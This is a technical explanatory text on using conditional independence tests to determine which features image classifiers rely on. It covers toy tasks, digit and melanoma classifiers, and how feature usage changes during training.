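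The network had a single filter with six weights. It slid the filter across the image, kept the strongest response and added a constant. It could therefore detect only one pattern, and anyone could see which one by reading the weights. After ten epochs of training on 10,000 images, it classified every test image correctly.

For each pattern, Reimers and colleagues computed a feature that measures how well the pattern matches the image at the position where it fits best. The squared correlation between this feature and the network's output was at least 0.978 for all seven patterns, so correlation could not identify the one in the filter. They then used partial correlation, which subtracts each class's average from the feature and from the output and correlates what is left. The p-value is the probability of seeing at least this much dependence by chance if there is none. It was 0.000 for the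 pattern in the filter and between 0.38 and 0.98 for the other six, far above the threshold of 0.05.

Noise makes it possible to distinguish the used pattern from the unused ones. Going from a box to a cross leaves at least one of a pattern's six pixels mismatched, which changes the pattern's score by about 0.9, while noise typically changes it by about 0.07, so the class accounts for nearly all the variation in every score. Among boxes alone, only the noise remains. The network's output follows the noise in the pixels that its filter matches, while the other patterns' scores reflect noise in other places. With six unused patterns and a threshold of 0.05, the chance of at least one false positive was roughly one in four, and none occurred.

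Reimers and colleagues also tested an object recogniser on MS COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with 80 kinds of labelled object. The recogniser's developers had mirrored training images left to right at random, so its output should not depend on whether an object is in the left or right half. The test found such a dependence for only one kind of object, the computer mouse, but found dependence on the top or bottom half, which mirroring does not equalise, for 25 kinds. This is a useful check because it uses real photographs and has a fairly clear expected answer.

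### Shuffling within classes and taking a vote

Two unrelated variables almost always show some dependence in a finite sample, so a test must estimate how much dependence chance could produce. It must also detect curved relationships. If very smooth and very ragged outlines both raise a score, the correlation between raggedness and score may be zero even though the score depends on raggedness. For their experiments on networks in training, Penzel and colleagues chose three tests that can detect such relationships.

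The conditional Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, or cHSIC, works with similarities between pairs of images. For two values v₁ and v₂ of the same variable, the similarity is

k(v₁, v₂) = exp(−(v₁ − v₂)² / 2σ²)

This is 1 for identical values and approaches 0 as they move apart. Penzel and colleagues set σ to the median distance between pairs of values. The test statistic is large if images with similar feature values also tend to have similar predictions, beyond what their labels explain.

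To find out how large the statistic would be by chance, they shuffle the feature values among the melanomas and, separately, among the moles. They shuffle the predictions the same way, recompute the statistic, and repeat this 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give at least as large a statistic as the real data. Shuffling within each diagnosis removes any direct link between feature and prediction but keeps their links to the diagnosis. If the shuffle mixed the diagnoses, even the colour-only network above would seem to use asymmetry.

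Suppose that among four melanomas, and separately among four moles, a rounder outline always goes with a lower score. There are 24 × 24 = 576 ways to reassign the scores within the two groups, and only one produces this order in both. The probability of getting it by chance, which is the p-value, is therefore 1/576, or about 0.002.

The randomised conditional correlation test, or RCoT, approximates a similar kernel test with much less computation. It turns each variable into random cosine waves, with five for the feature, five for the prediction and 25 for the label. It then subtracts from the other ten whatever the label's waves can predict, and checks whether the remainders for the feature correlate with those for the prediction. Its computing time grows in proportion to the number of images. The other two tests' computing times grow faster, so Penzel and colleagues ran them on random samples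 of 1,000 images.

The last test, CMIknn, estimates I(F;P|Y) from the distances between neighbouring data points. If feature and prediction are dependent within a class, the points cluster along a line or curve instead of filling an area, so more of them have close neighbours. Each neighbourhood contains 10% of the sample. To obtain a p-value, the test swaps feature values only between cases with similar labels.

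Penzel and colleagues count a feature as used if at least two of the three tests give a p-value below 0.01. If each test independently had a 1% chance of a false positive, two or more would give false positives together about 3 times in 10,000. The actual protection against false positives is weaker, because the tests are run on the same predictions and two of them use the same kind of kernel.

The tests can also disagree so much that a single test decides the vote. In *Towards Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, Penzel and Denzler (2025) trained one network on ordinary photographs of cats and dogs, one on dark cats and light dogs, and one on light cats and dark dogs. They then tested whether each network used fur colour and background brightness, with partial correlation in place of RCoT and a threshold of 0.05. CMIknn was positive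 in all six cases and cHSIC in none, so partial correlation decided every vote. By these votes, all three networks used fur colour, and only the two trained on biased photographs used background brightness.

### A theorem about continuous labels

Penzel and colleagues justify the vote partly by a theorem from Shah and Peters (2018), *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*. The theorem applies when the variable held fixed is continuous, such as temperature. If a test keeps its false positive rate at or below 1% for every continuous distribution in which the two variables are conditionally independent, it also detects real dependence at most 1% of the time, however much data it has. No useful test is therefore valid for all continuous distributions, so researchers must use what they know about their data to rule some of them out.

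A continuous variable almost never takes the same value twice, so nobody can compare cases with exactly the same value. Every test therefore has to assume something about how cases with nearby values are related.

This theorem does not apply to a melanoma classifier, because a diagnosis has only a few possible values. Shah and Peters make this exception for a variable with two values, because one can test for ordinary independence in each group and combine the results. Shuffling within each diagnosis then keeps false positives under control. Using several tests is still useful in practice, since each detects some kinds of dependence better than others.

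### Twelve features of a skin lesion

In 2021, Reimers and colleagues applied the method to 23 fully trained skin lesion classifiers. Nine of them scored lesions for melanoma and six for seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. The other eight were the outputs of a single ensemble, one for each of eight diagnoses.

Reimers and colleagues tested twelve features. Four came from the ABCD rule, a checklist in which dermatologists add up scores for asymmetry, border, colour and dermoscopic structures (patterns visible under a skin microscope). Four were known biases that should not influence a diagnosis, including the large colourful patches that one research project had placed next to children's moles. The other four were control features with little or no useful information. The table shows how many classifiers they found to use each feature.

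| Feature | How they computed it | Classifiers, of 23 |
|---|---|---|
| Asymmetry | Number of perpendicular axes of near symmetry | 9 |
| Border | 4π × area / perimeter² | 15 |
| Colour | How many of six listed colours occur in the lesion | 6 |
| Dermoscopic structures | How many of five kinds occur, from annotated images | 6 |
| Age | Patient record, to the nearest five years | 20 |
| Sex | Patient record | 4 |
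| Skin colour | Main colour variation in the photograph's top left corner | 14 |
| Colourful patches | Area of the patches | 22 |
| Orientation | Angle of the lesion's long axis | 0 |
| Random symmetry | Overlap after flips about a random axis and its perpendicular | 0 |
| Image number | Position in the image archive | 2 |
| Digit class | Output of a handwritten-digit classifier for the lesion's outline | 0 |

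These results also come from a majority vote at a threshold of 0.01, but with different tests. The first was partial correlation. The second was the fast conditional independence test, which checks whether a decision tree can predict one variable better with the help of the other. The third was HSIC, a simpler test related to cHSIC, applied after subtracting the class averages. Recounting the individual test results gives 1 instead of 0 for random symmetry, and 4 instead of 6 for dermoscopic structures.

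The control features gave 2 positive results in 92 attempts, both for the image number. Both may be correct, because images from the same source have consecutive numbers in the archive, so a classifier that responds to one clinic's camera would give predictions that vary with the number. The vote therefore seems to produce few false positives. Reimers and colleagues could not check how often it misses a feature, because there is no agreed list of features that a network must use.

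HSIC alone was positive for the control features in 12 of 92 tests, when a threshold of 0.01 should produce about one false positive. The shuffling may be part of the reason, because it appears to have been done across all classes after the class averages were subtracted. If both a feature and the scores vary more among melanomas than among moles, the remainders will tend to be large in the same images, even if the two are unrelated within each class. Shah and Peters give an example of this failure with a continuous variable. Later work avoids it by shuffling within each label.

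The same problem may affect the result for dermoscopic structures, where HSIC was positive for 20 classifiers and partial correlation for only four. Reimers and colleagues infer that many structures make a lesion harder to classify without favouring any diagnosis, but a difference in spread between the classes could also produce this pattern.

The 23 classifiers are also not all independent of one another. The nine for melanoma use three network designs, each with three ways of combining its predictions for altered copies of an image, and eight classifiers are outputs of one ensemble. Even so, the results for age and patches recur across all the designs, so they are unlikely to be accidents of one network.

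### What the scores measure

A test result applies to a feature as the researchers computed it, which may differ from what its name suggests. A dermatologist scores the border by dividing it into eight segments and counting those where the colour ends abruptly. The formula in the table instead gives 1 for a circle, 0.79 for a square and less for longer or more ragged shapes. It measures the shape of the outline, not how sharply the lesion's colour ends, so the 15 positive results for "border" are evidence about shape.

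The colour score is cruder. Reimers and colleagues define a range of hue, saturation and brightness for each of white, red, light brown, dark brown, blue-grey and black, and count a colour as present if even one pixel falls in its range. One dark hair across a lesion could add black to the lesion's score. The ranges for red and light brown overlap, so one pixel can count as both, while a brown pixel of 65% brightness counts as neither light nor dark brown. Reimers and colleagues found that only 6 of 23 classifiers used colour, and suggest this is because neural networks may rely more on shape. Errors in the colour score are at least as plausible an explanation, since they make any real dependence on colour harder to detect.

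Results can also change with the test images. In their 2020 paper, Reimers, Runge and Denzler used RCoT and a small validation set to test a classifier of the same general design as the fifteen. They found that it used shape symmetry to recognise seborrhoeic keratosis (p = 0.022) but not melanoma (p = 0.632). The 2021 study, which used about 10,000 images and a vote, found the reverse. All nine melanoma classifiers used asymmetry, and none of the six keratosis classifiers did. The larger study deserves more weight, but the reversal is a reason to be cautious about any single p-value.

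### Features that vary together

The causal graph divides the input into the feature of interest and other features that are independent of it. Real features are rarely so separate. Suppose that, within each diagnosis, half the lesions are lopsided, half have many colours, and the two properties agree in 80% of lesions. A network gives higher scores to lesions with many colours and ignores shape. Asymmetry and the prediction then share

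1 + 0.8 log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2 ≈ 0.28 bits

of information within each diagnosis. A good test will correctly detect this dependence, but making a lesion symmetric while keeping its colours would not change its score.

All the photographs with colourful patches, for example, show harmless moles in children and come from a single project. A classifier that responds to children's skin or to that project's camera could therefore give predictions that vary with the area of the patches without using the patches themselves. The result for vertical position in MS COCO has a similar weakness. Objects low in a photograph are often nearer to the camera and therefore larger, and the recogniser's output depended on an object's area for 73 of the 80 kinds.

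In *Analyzing the Behavior of Cauliflower Harvest-Readiness Models by Investigating Feature Relevances*, Penzel, Kierdorf and colleagues tested which features a network used to judge whether plants in drone images of a cauliflower field were ready for harvest. The tests indicated that it used both the recording date and the brightness of the image. But some recording days were sunnier than others, so the date and the brightness contain some of the same information. The tests alone cannot establish whether the network uses both or only one.

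One remedy is to hold the competing feature fixed as well. In the invented example, asymmetry and the prediction are independent among lesions that share both a diagnosis and a colour score. The remedy works only if the researchers have thought of the competing feature and can measure it. Each additional feature held fixed leaves fewer comparable images. If an added feature is continuous, like brightness, Shah and Peters's theorem applies after all.

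Two features cannot be told apart, even in principle, if one is an invertible function of the other, as the area of a circle is of its diameter. Both contain the same information, so they are equally dependent on the prediction. Reimers, Runge and Denzler accept this, because there would be no fact about which of the two the network uses. A feature that contains a relevant feature as one of its parts will also pass the test.

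### Missed features and weak effects

A network may use a feature even when there is no dependence for the test to find. Suppose it gives a high score when a lesion is both lopsided and multicoloured, or neither, and a low score otherwise. If half of the lopsided lesions and half of the symmetric ones in each diagnosis are multicoloured, the two groups will have the same distribution of scores. The dependence is then zero, even though changing whether a lesion is lopsided always changes its score. Reimers and colleagues acknowledged in 2021 that the method cannot detect effects on individual images that leave the overall distribution unchanged. The method also fails when a classifier's output barely varies within a class, as can happen when a network is confident and correct.

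A negative result is weaker evidence than a positive one, especially in small samples. In 2020, Reimers, Runge and Denzler used 120 photographs to test a network that distinguishes two species of sparrow. They found no dependence on the size or hue of the birds' yellow face markings or white throats, which ornithologists use to tell the species apart, and concluded that the network probably relied on other, less interpretable features. But with 120 images and a threshold of 0.05, even a simple correlation has to reach about 0.18 to count as significant, so the network may have made modest use of these features.

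With 10,000 images and a threshold of 0.01, a correlation of 0.03 is statistically significant, although it explains less than a tenth of a percent of the variation. The p-value therefore does not measure how strongly a network relies on a feature. In the published version, *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (2026), Penzel and Denzler object that the test gives only a yes or no and does not describe how the output changes. For the cauliflower networks, the researchers partly addressed this by plotting predictions against feature values, separately for each label. The plots show the direction and rough size of a trend, but another, correlated feature may still cause it.

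Researchers must also supply the list of features, because the method does not propose any. If a network relies mainly on a feature that nobody thought to include, every test could come out negative.

### Cause or association

The researchers who developed the method have become more cautious about what it proves. In 2020, Reimers, Runge and Denzler called a feature relevant if it causes the prediction in Judea Pearl's sense, meaning that changing the feature would change the prediction. Two years later, Penzel and colleagues claimed only that the test detects a flow of information, and described this as a step towards a causal analysis.

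By 2025, Penzel and Denzler had classed the method as associational. They use Pearl's three levels of causal knowledge: associations between variables as they naturally occur, the effects of interventions, and counterfactuals about what would have happened in a particular case. It has been proved that data from one level are not, in general, enough to answer questions at a higher one. The dependence test compares images that already differ and never changes a feature, so its data belong to the lowest level.

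This does not refute the 2020 argument, because assumptions about the causal graph can provide information missing from the data. The key assumption holds for the box-and-cross images, because the noise in each pixel is independent of the rest, but it usually fails for photographs of skin. When it fails, a positive result for asymmetry supports only the conclusion that the prediction varies with asymmetry among lesions with the same diagnosis. This could be because the network uses asymmetry or because it uses something that varies with asymmetry.

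## Toy data and handwritten digits, where the number of used features falls

Dependence tests are easiest to interpret on artificial data, where researchers decide which features vary together and which determine the label. Penzel and colleagues therefore began with a toy task before moving to digits and skin lesions, in a study presented at a 2022 workshop of the European Conference on Computer Vision. They hoped that tracking features would help developers notice when a network starts using a misleading one and intervene during training.

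They started from the two phases that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported, and argued that compression in a network's layers must also affect which features the network uses. They expected a network to discard features with no useful information and concentrate on those that help with the task.

The best test of this prediction uses a set of features that is called extensive because the features together contain enough information to classify every input correctly, though some may be irrelevant. A network that solves the task must then use at least one feature in the set. If the set is not extensive, a fall in the number of used features might only mean that the network has switched to a feature outside it. Relative feature usage also depends on how many useless features the set includes. A network that uses two features has a relative usage of 2% in a set of 100 and 100% in a set of two.

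### Two useful inputs among a hundred

In the toy task, each input starts as a list of 100 random numbers between 0 and 1. Half of the lists stay unchanged and form the positive class. The other half form the negative class, and in each of these either the first or the last number, chosen at random, is made negative. An input is positive exactly when its first and last numbers are both above zero, and the 98 numbers between them are noise. The features are the 100 numbers, so the set is extensive.

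The network had three hidden layers of 128, 128 and 35 ReLU units. Penzel and colleagues trained it on 10,000 examples and tested it on another 1,000. After every epoch, they applied their three dependence tests to each of the 100 numbers and took the majority vote. They ended training after 67 epochs, when the network had stopped improving.

The noise inputs are independent of everything else in the data, so none can pass the test merely by varying with a useful input. The first and last numbers vary together, because exactly one of them is negative in every negative example. If a network responded only to the first number, its scores would therefore also vary with the last, and the tests would count both as used. But such a network could classify at most 75% of examples correctly, because it would miss every negative example in which the last number had changed sign. The trained network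 did much better, so it must have used both.

### What a straight boundary can achieve

For comparison, Penzel and colleagues trained a linear classifier, which adds up weighted inputs and compares the total with a threshold. Its accuracy was 0.869, close to the calculated maximum for this kind of classifier.

The two useful inputs play the same role, so give them equal weight and ignore the noise. The rule then predicts the positive class when

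x₁ + x₁₀₀ > c

for some threshold c between 0 and 1. In a positive example, the two numbers are a random point in a square with sides of length 1. The rule is wrong when their sum is below c, which happens in a triangle at one corner of the square with an area of c²/2. In a negative example, the sum is the difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1. The rule is wrong when this difference exceeds c, and the probability of that is (1 − c)²/2. Since the classes are equally common, the overall error rate is

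½ [c²/2 + (1 − c)²/2]

This is smallest at c = 0.5, where each class has an error rate of one eighth, so the accuracy is 0.875. The rule fails, for example, on a positive input with values 0.1 and 0.2, and on a negative one with −0.1 and 0.9. With 1,000 test examples, chance typically shifts an accuracy near this level by about 0.01, so the measured 0.869 agrees with the calculation.

A network can do better by bending the boundary. It makes no errors if it requires both numbers to be above zero, rather than a high sum.

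### From 26 inputs to two

The network used 26 of the 100 inputs at the start, according to the vote. By about epoch 13, it used three inputs and was as accurate as the linear classifier, which also used three. Its accuracy then stayed level for about 20 epochs. After around epoch 30, it rose clearly above the linear classifier's, and from epoch 45 the network used only the first and last inputs by the vote's count.

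Penzel and colleagues also used 200,000 new points to plot the boundary between the two predicted classes. It was nearly straight at epoch 13, became sharper during the plateau, and then began to bend. So almost all of the narrowing, from 26 inputs to three, happened before the network did anything a linear classifier could not do.

Networks often go through a linear stage early in training. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, measured how much of a network's success a linear classifier can explain. With F for the network's prediction, L for the linear classifier's prediction and Y for the label, they computed

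I(F;Y) − I(F;Y|L)

The second term is the information the network has about the label beyond what the linear prediction supplies. On digits, photographs and an artificial task with 100 inputs, the linear classifier explained most of the network's success until the network matched the classifier's accuracy. In one photograph task, it explained 80% of the network's success at that point, compared with 31% for a random classifier of equal accuracy. The networks kept this linear part as they later learned more complicated rules. The toy network's plateau fits this pattern well.

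Before training, the network's weights are random, so every unit in the first layer mixes all 100 inputs, and the output varies slightly with each of them. In this sense the untrained network uses every input, but the vote could detect only 26 of them.

This number depends on the size of the test set, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the output is a random weighted sum of the inputs. Each input then accounts for about 1% of the output's variance, so its correlation with the output is typically about 0.1. With 1,000 test examples, a correlation must exceed about 0.08 to be significant at the 0.01 level, so a simple correlation test would count about 44 inputs as used. With 10,000 examples, it would count about 80 for the same network.

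### The third input

Penzel and colleagues suggest that the third input appeared because the boundary was slightly tilted, which would mean that the network gave a small weight to one of the noise inputs. It could also have appeared by chance. A test at the 0.01 level, applied to 100 features, gives about one false positive on average. The majority vote lowers this number, but all three tests use the same 1,000 examples, in which a noise input may happen to correlate with the useful ones. The third input persisted through the plateau, but a chance result could have done so too, since the test examples stayed the same and the predictions changed little.

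The size of the tilt is also a problem for their explanation. To reach a correlation of 0.08 with the output within each class, a noise input would need about 12% of the weight of a useful input. A linear rule fitted to 10,000 examples by least squares would typically give it only about 2%. Remnants of the random starting weights could produce a larger tilt, so this calculation does not rule out their explanation. Testing on new examples could settle the question, because a chance correlation would probably disappear and a real tilt would remain.

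### Fading noise inputs

The number of used inputs can fall even if the network never reduces its weights on the noise. Suppose again that the output is a weighted sum, and that the two useful weights grow to 50 times the typical noise weight. The typical correlation between a noise input and the output then drops from 0.1 to 0.014, which is too small to distinguish from zero in a sample of 1,000. The number of used inputs would fall to about two, even though the network would still respond to each noise input as much as before.

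Training can also shrink the noise weights themselves. Beneventano, Pinto and Poggio (2024), in *How Neural Networks Learn the Support is an Implicit Regularization Effect*, studied this process in linear networks whose irrelevant inputs do not correlate with the relevant ones. They proved that each step of stochastic gradient descent multiplies a first-layer weight on an irrelevant input xⱼ, on average, by

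1 − η a E[xⱼ²] − (η²/2b) a² c²

Here η is the step size, b is the number of examples in a batch, and E[xⱼ²] is the average of the input's square. The quantity a measures how strongly the later layers pass on the signal, and c depends on the distribution of the irrelevant inputs. The toy inputs have an average square of 1/3, so if η is 0.001 and a is 1, the middle term alone halves the weight in about 2,100 steps.

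The last term comes from the random choice of batches and is larger when batches are small. It disappears when every step uses the whole training set. In that case, a network often learns to ignore irrelevant inputs in its later layers, while the first layer keeps its random weights on them. Beneventano and colleagues found the same difference in experiments with ReLU networks. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) gives this result as an example of how noisy training steps can erase traces of a network's starting weights.

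Some of this shrinking happens after the training error has levelled off, as the network moves between sets of weights that fit the data about equally well. A dependence test would largely miss this part because it uses only the network's predictions, which hardly change. Penzel and colleagues report only the tests, the accuracy and the boundary, so we would have to inspect the toy network's weights to know whether its noise weights shrank or its other weights just grew larger.

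The toy task also makes concentration easy. Only the two useful inputs can be negative, which gives them more than three times the variance of the others over the whole data set, so they stand out even without the labels.

### Threes, eights and distances to prototypes

Penzel and colleagues next trained a network to tell handwritten threes from eights. It had three layers of small filters, with 8 in the first and 16 in each of the others. After these layers, the network averaged each filter's response over the image, and a final layer combined the averages. They trained it for 500 epochs and tested which features it used after each one, again with samples of 1,000 images for the two slower tests.

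The features had to be more elaborate than single pixels, which mean little on their own. Penzel and colleagues chose the distances between an image and 20 prototypes, each of which is a picture that represents a class. Ten prototypes represent the digits from 0 to 9. The other ten represent items of clothing, such as sandals and coats, from a data set called Fashion-MNIST. For an image u and a prototype v, the cosine distance is

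1 − (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

after subtracting the average test image from both. It is 0 when the two patterns of light and dark match up to overall strength, 1 when they are unrelated, and 2 when they are opposite. This set of features may not be extensive. Penzel and colleagues expected the network to prefer digits to clothing and to rely mainly on the distances to the three and the eight.

In the first few epochs, the network used most of the 20 distances. The main exception was the distance to the three, which it started using only later. Usage then dropped substantially while accuracy on the test images rose, and the network ended up using fewer than half. In the later stages, it relied most on the distances to the three, the eight and the six. Penzel and colleagues mention similar falls for other pairs of digits.

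However, the remaining features included about as many clothing distances as digit distances, so the network had not simply kept the relevant ones. The results were also noisy, with individual features switching between used and unused. Penzel and colleagues point out that, on average, the test images are about equally far from all the prototypes except the three and the eight, so the differences between the other 18 features may be small compared with the noise.

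### Twenty overlapping features

The 20 distances are much harder to separate than the toy inputs, because they all come from the same pixels. Slanting a handwritten three changes its distance to many prototypes at once. A network that responds to slant will therefore give scores that vary with many of the distances, even though it computes none of them.

The distances to the three and the eight may even carry the same information. Penzel and colleagues do not explain how they made the prototypes, but a common choice is the average image of each class. Since the test set contains only threes and eights, in roughly equal numbers, the average test image would lie almost halfway between these two prototypes. Subtracting this average would leave the prototypes pointing in nearly opposite directions, so the two distances would add up to almost exactly 2 for every image. Either distance would then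 determine the other, and a reliable test should give the same result for both. If so, the late arrival of the three would be evidence that the test results are unstable, not that the network learned about threes later than eights.

Overlap might also explain the use of the six, which Penzel and colleagues did not expect. They suggest they may have stopped training too early. But an eight and a six both have a stroke at the lower left, where a three is open. Images with more ink there are probably closer to the prototype of the six and more likely to receive a high score for eight. The distance to the six would then vary with the predictions no matter how long training lasted.

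### The test that disagreed

Throughout training, CMIknn indicated that the network used nearly all 20 distances. Penzel and colleagues treat this as a failure of the test because cHSIC and RCoT both indicated that the network used fewer. They also cite Shah and Peters's theorem, but it does not apply to a label with two values. The agreement between cHSIC and RCoT is also limited evidence, since both rely on the same kind of kernel.

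Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis (2026) note in *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* that nearest-neighbour tests, such as CMIknn, usually need larger samples than simpler tests, and that their results depend on the number of neighbours and the distance measure. Kernel tests are also sensitive to settings, such as the kernel width and, for RCoT, the number of random waves.

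The two-valued label could also cause problems. *Conditional independence testing based on a nearest-neighbor estimator of conditional mutual information* (2017), which introduced CMIknn, concentrates on continuous variables. The test swaps feature values only among a case's five nearest neighbours by label. With only two labels, hundreds of cases tie for nearest, and the result may depend on how the program breaks the ties.

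Popescu, Gerhardus and Runge (2023), in *Non-parametric Conditional Independence Testing for Mixed Continuous-Categorical Variables*, instead shuffle freely within each class for such labels, as cHSIC does. They also examined how related nearest-neighbour estimators handle categories. A case's neighbours may come from the other class, where the feature and the prediction may be related differently, and the estimate can be biased towards zero. Both problems make a test more likely to miss real dependence, whereas CMIknn showed more dependence than the other tests.

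CMIknn may therefore have been right. If the distances overlap as much as their construction suggests, the network's scores probably vary with nearly all of them within each class. The vote would then have recorded only the dependences strong enough for the kernel tests to detect, and its fall would mean that many dependences had weakened without disappearing. Shuffling the features within each class and rerunning CMIknn would be a simple check, since CMIknn should then report almost no features as used.

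### Changes after accuracy has levelled off

Penzel and colleagues conclude that both networks began by using more features than were helpful and converged on features that carry useful information. The toy experiment supports this more strongly, because they knew in advance which two inputs mattered. The digit experiment is evidence that the number of detected features fell, but not clear evidence that the network came to prefer relevant ones. Penzel and colleagues report only one training run for each task, so it is unknown how much the starting count, the third toy input or the use of the six would vary with different starting weights.

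In both tasks, the network kept changing after its accuracy had levelled off. The digit network improved only slightly after epoch 70, but its feature usage continued to shift. The toy network's boundary became sharper over 20 epochs without any gain in accuracy. This can happen because accuracy depends only on which class gets the highest score. If the score for the correct class rises from 0.6 to 0.9, accuracy stays the same, but the dependence between scores and features may change.

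More precise evidence comes from particle physics, where networks often have a few dozen inputs with known meanings. Klute, Monsch and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting the predictions of neural network classification*, measured the influence of an input xⱼ by its average effect on the output ŷ over N examples:

(1/N) Σ |∂ŷ/∂xⱼ|

The average absolute first derivative measures how much the output changes per small change in an input. Second derivatives measure how much the effect of one input depends on the value of another. Unlike a dependence test, this method is based on how the output responds when an input changes, and it gives a degree of influence instead of a yes or no.

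Klute and colleagues repeated each training 100 times with different starting weights. In their simplest task, which had two inputs and two overlapping clouds of points, the joint influence of the inputs fell by about a quarter between epochs 120 and 1,000, while the training error did not visibly change after the early epochs. A flat training error is stronger evidence than a plateau in accuracy, because the error also reflects how confident the predictions are. The 100 networks differed little, so the result did not come from one unusual run.

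They then trained networks to separate two kinds of simulated particle collision, using 20 inputs. One input, the direction of a particle around the beam, contained no information about the kind of collision. Its influence started low and stayed roughly constant for 600 epochs. The influence of the useful inputs changed much more. A score that helps identify jets of particles from bottom quarks gained influence quickly but began to lose it after about 20 epochs. The influence of an angle between two momenta grew more slowly and overtook that of the score at around epoch 300.

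The useless input never had a large influence that training could remove. In the toy task, too, the 24 inputs that dropped out of the count may have kept a small, steady influence while the influence of the two useful inputs grew.

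## Melanoma classifiers, where the number of used features rises

The number of used features fell during training in the toy and digit tasks, but it rose when Penzel and colleagues trained larger networks to recognise melanoma. These networks used few or almost none of the listed features at the start of training and more than half by the end.

The photographs came from the ISIC archive, a public collection of skin lesion images. Of these, 5,598 showed melanomas and 27,878 showed nevi (harmless moles). A fifth of the photographs, about 6,700, served as the test set. A program that labeled every image a nevus would be right 83% of the time, so Penzel and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes. That program's balanced accuracy would be 50%.

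They trained EfficientNet-B0, a compact image classifier, in two ways. One network started from random weights. The other started from weights pretrained on ImageNet and then continued training on lesions, which is called fine-tuning. In a preliminary comparison, pretrained networks reached an average balanced accuracy of 0.829, and networks trained from scratch reached 0.785.

The twelve features were the same as in the 2021 study of finished classifiers: four medical features, four known biases and four control features that should contain little information.

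The three dependence tests were run after each of about 1,000 batches. A weight update took about 0.24 seconds and a single test about 2 seconds, so running all three tests on all twelve features in sequence would take about 300 times as long as the update.

### From three features, or none, to about seven

Before the first batch, the pretrained network used three of the twelve features (25%), while the other network used almost none. After about 200 batches, both used about seven (roughly 60%). The pretrained network's usage was fairly stable, but the other network's fluctuated widely from one batch to the next.

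A pretrained network can use lesion features before it has been trained on any lesions. ImageNet has 1,000 categories, so a network with two outputs needs a new final layer, which normally starts with random weights. The first scores are therefore a random mixture of whatever the pretrained layers encode. A positive test at this stage means that the mixture varies with the feature, not that training has selected it for diagnosis. The pretrained network already responded to several features, including the colourful patches.

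By the end of training, both networks used all four bias features (age, sex, skin colour and colourful patches), the colour score and the image number, which probably stands in for the image's source. They differed mainly in one further medical feature, with the pretrained network relying more on border irregularity and the other on dermoscopic structures. Together with the six shared features, that makes seven of twelve, or 58%, which matches the overall share.

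Penzel and colleagues also trained a second network from different random weights. Its feature usage was very similar to the first network's, including the dermoscopic structures, but it also used the lesion's orientation, which none of the 23 classifiers in the 2021 study had used. The orientation may reflect another bias in the archive, for example if one clinic tended to line up lesions in the same direction.

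They conclude that pretraining seems to have prevented the network from learning to use dermoscopic structures, which dermatologists consider useful. Three training runs are weak evidence for this. If each run independently had an equal chance of settling on borders or structures, the two networks trained from scratch would agree with each other and differ from the pretrained one a quarter of the time.

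Some variation between runs would not be surprising, because a network can make up for the loss of any one medical feature. In *Investigating the ABCDE Rule in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Bolelli, Lumetti and colleagues (2025) removed one feature at a time from ISIC images and trained a new network on each altered set. They measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen melanoma gets a higher score than a randomly chosen lesion of another kind, so 0.5 is chance. The table shows their results for EfficientNet-B3, a larger network from the same family as the one above.

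| Images used for training and testing | AUC |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.967 |
| Lesion made symmetric by copying one quarter of it | 0.945 |
| Border covered by a thick black line | 0.961 |
| Converted to grey | 0.956 |
| Only the lesion's outline, filled in | 0.802 |

This experiment measures what a network can do without. It doesn't show what the original network used, but it does explain how networks with different medical features could reach similar accuracy.

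### More features, mostly informative ones

The abstract of the 2022 study states that models concentrate on features relevant to the task, and describes this as a form of compression. The melanoma networks did come to favour informative features. Of the four features that should have contained little information, only the image number was used by all three networks. But the networks did not come to use fewer features overall. The study's conclusion applies the idea of compression only to the toy and digit networks.

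"Relevant" here means useful for predicting the labels in this archive. Five of the seven are bias features or the image number, and a doctor would not want a diagnosis to depend on which project took the photograph. Bolelli and colleagues dispute earlier claims of strong bias in ISIC data, arguing that networks may have relied on the lesion's size instead. But their own network's AUC fell from 0.967 to 0.798 on images from a hospital in Modena, where artefacts such as rulers and patches are rare or absent. The fall could be due to shortcuts that no longer worked, or to different cameras and patients.

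Penzel and colleagues attribute the rise to the complexity of the features. A network needs time to build layers that can capture features such as dermoscopic structures, whereas the toy network received its features directly as inputs. They add that their list of twelve features is far from extensive, so it cannot account for everything the networks used. For example, none of the twelve measures lesion size, although Bolelli and colleagues obtained an AUC of 0.72 using only the share of the image that the lesion covers.

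The complexity explanation is plausible, but the experiment could hardly have shown a fall in the number of used features. The network trained from scratch used almost none at the start, so the number had almost no room to fall. The list of features also contained little that a network could learn to ignore. The number can fall only if some features affect the output early in training but are useless for the diagnosis, like the 98 noise inputs in the toy task. The digit that a lesion's outline resembles is useless for the diagnosis, but it is hard to compute, so an untrained network is unlikely to respond to it.

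### Concept detectors in a scene classifier

Penzel and colleagues compare the rise with an earlier finding by Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, who counted the human concepts that match single units of a network. They collected images in which people had marked nearly 1,200 concepts, such as lamps, wheels and colours, mostly pixel by pixel. For each unit, they highlighted the places where its activation was in its top 0.5%. They then compared the highlighted area with the area marked for each concept:

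IoU = (area in both) / (area in either)

A unit counts as a detector of its best-matching concept if this score exceeds 0.04. Suppose a unit highlights 100,000 pixels, lamps cover 500,000, and the two areas share 30,000. The score is 30,000 / 570,000, or about 0.05, so the unit counts as a lamp detector even though it misses most of the lamp pixels.

Bau and colleagues applied this to checkpoints of AlexNet, an early image classifier, as it trained from random starting weights to recognise 205 kinds of scene. Detectors of objects and parts began to appear after about 10,000 batches of 256 images, roughly one pass through the 2.4 million training images. The units did not go through a stage of detecting textures or materials before they detected objects. Networks with different random starting weights ended with similar numbers of detectors.

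These results support the idea that networks build up complex features during training. But they concern what a network encodes, and the number of concepts with a detector can change without any change in what the network uses. Bau and colleagues showed this by rotating a layer's activations, so that each new unit was a mixture of the old ones, and reversing the rotation before the next layer. The predictions stayed exactly the same, but the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. The growth in detectors is therefore analogous to the rise in feature usage but does not measure it.

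### Learning to extract and learning to ignore

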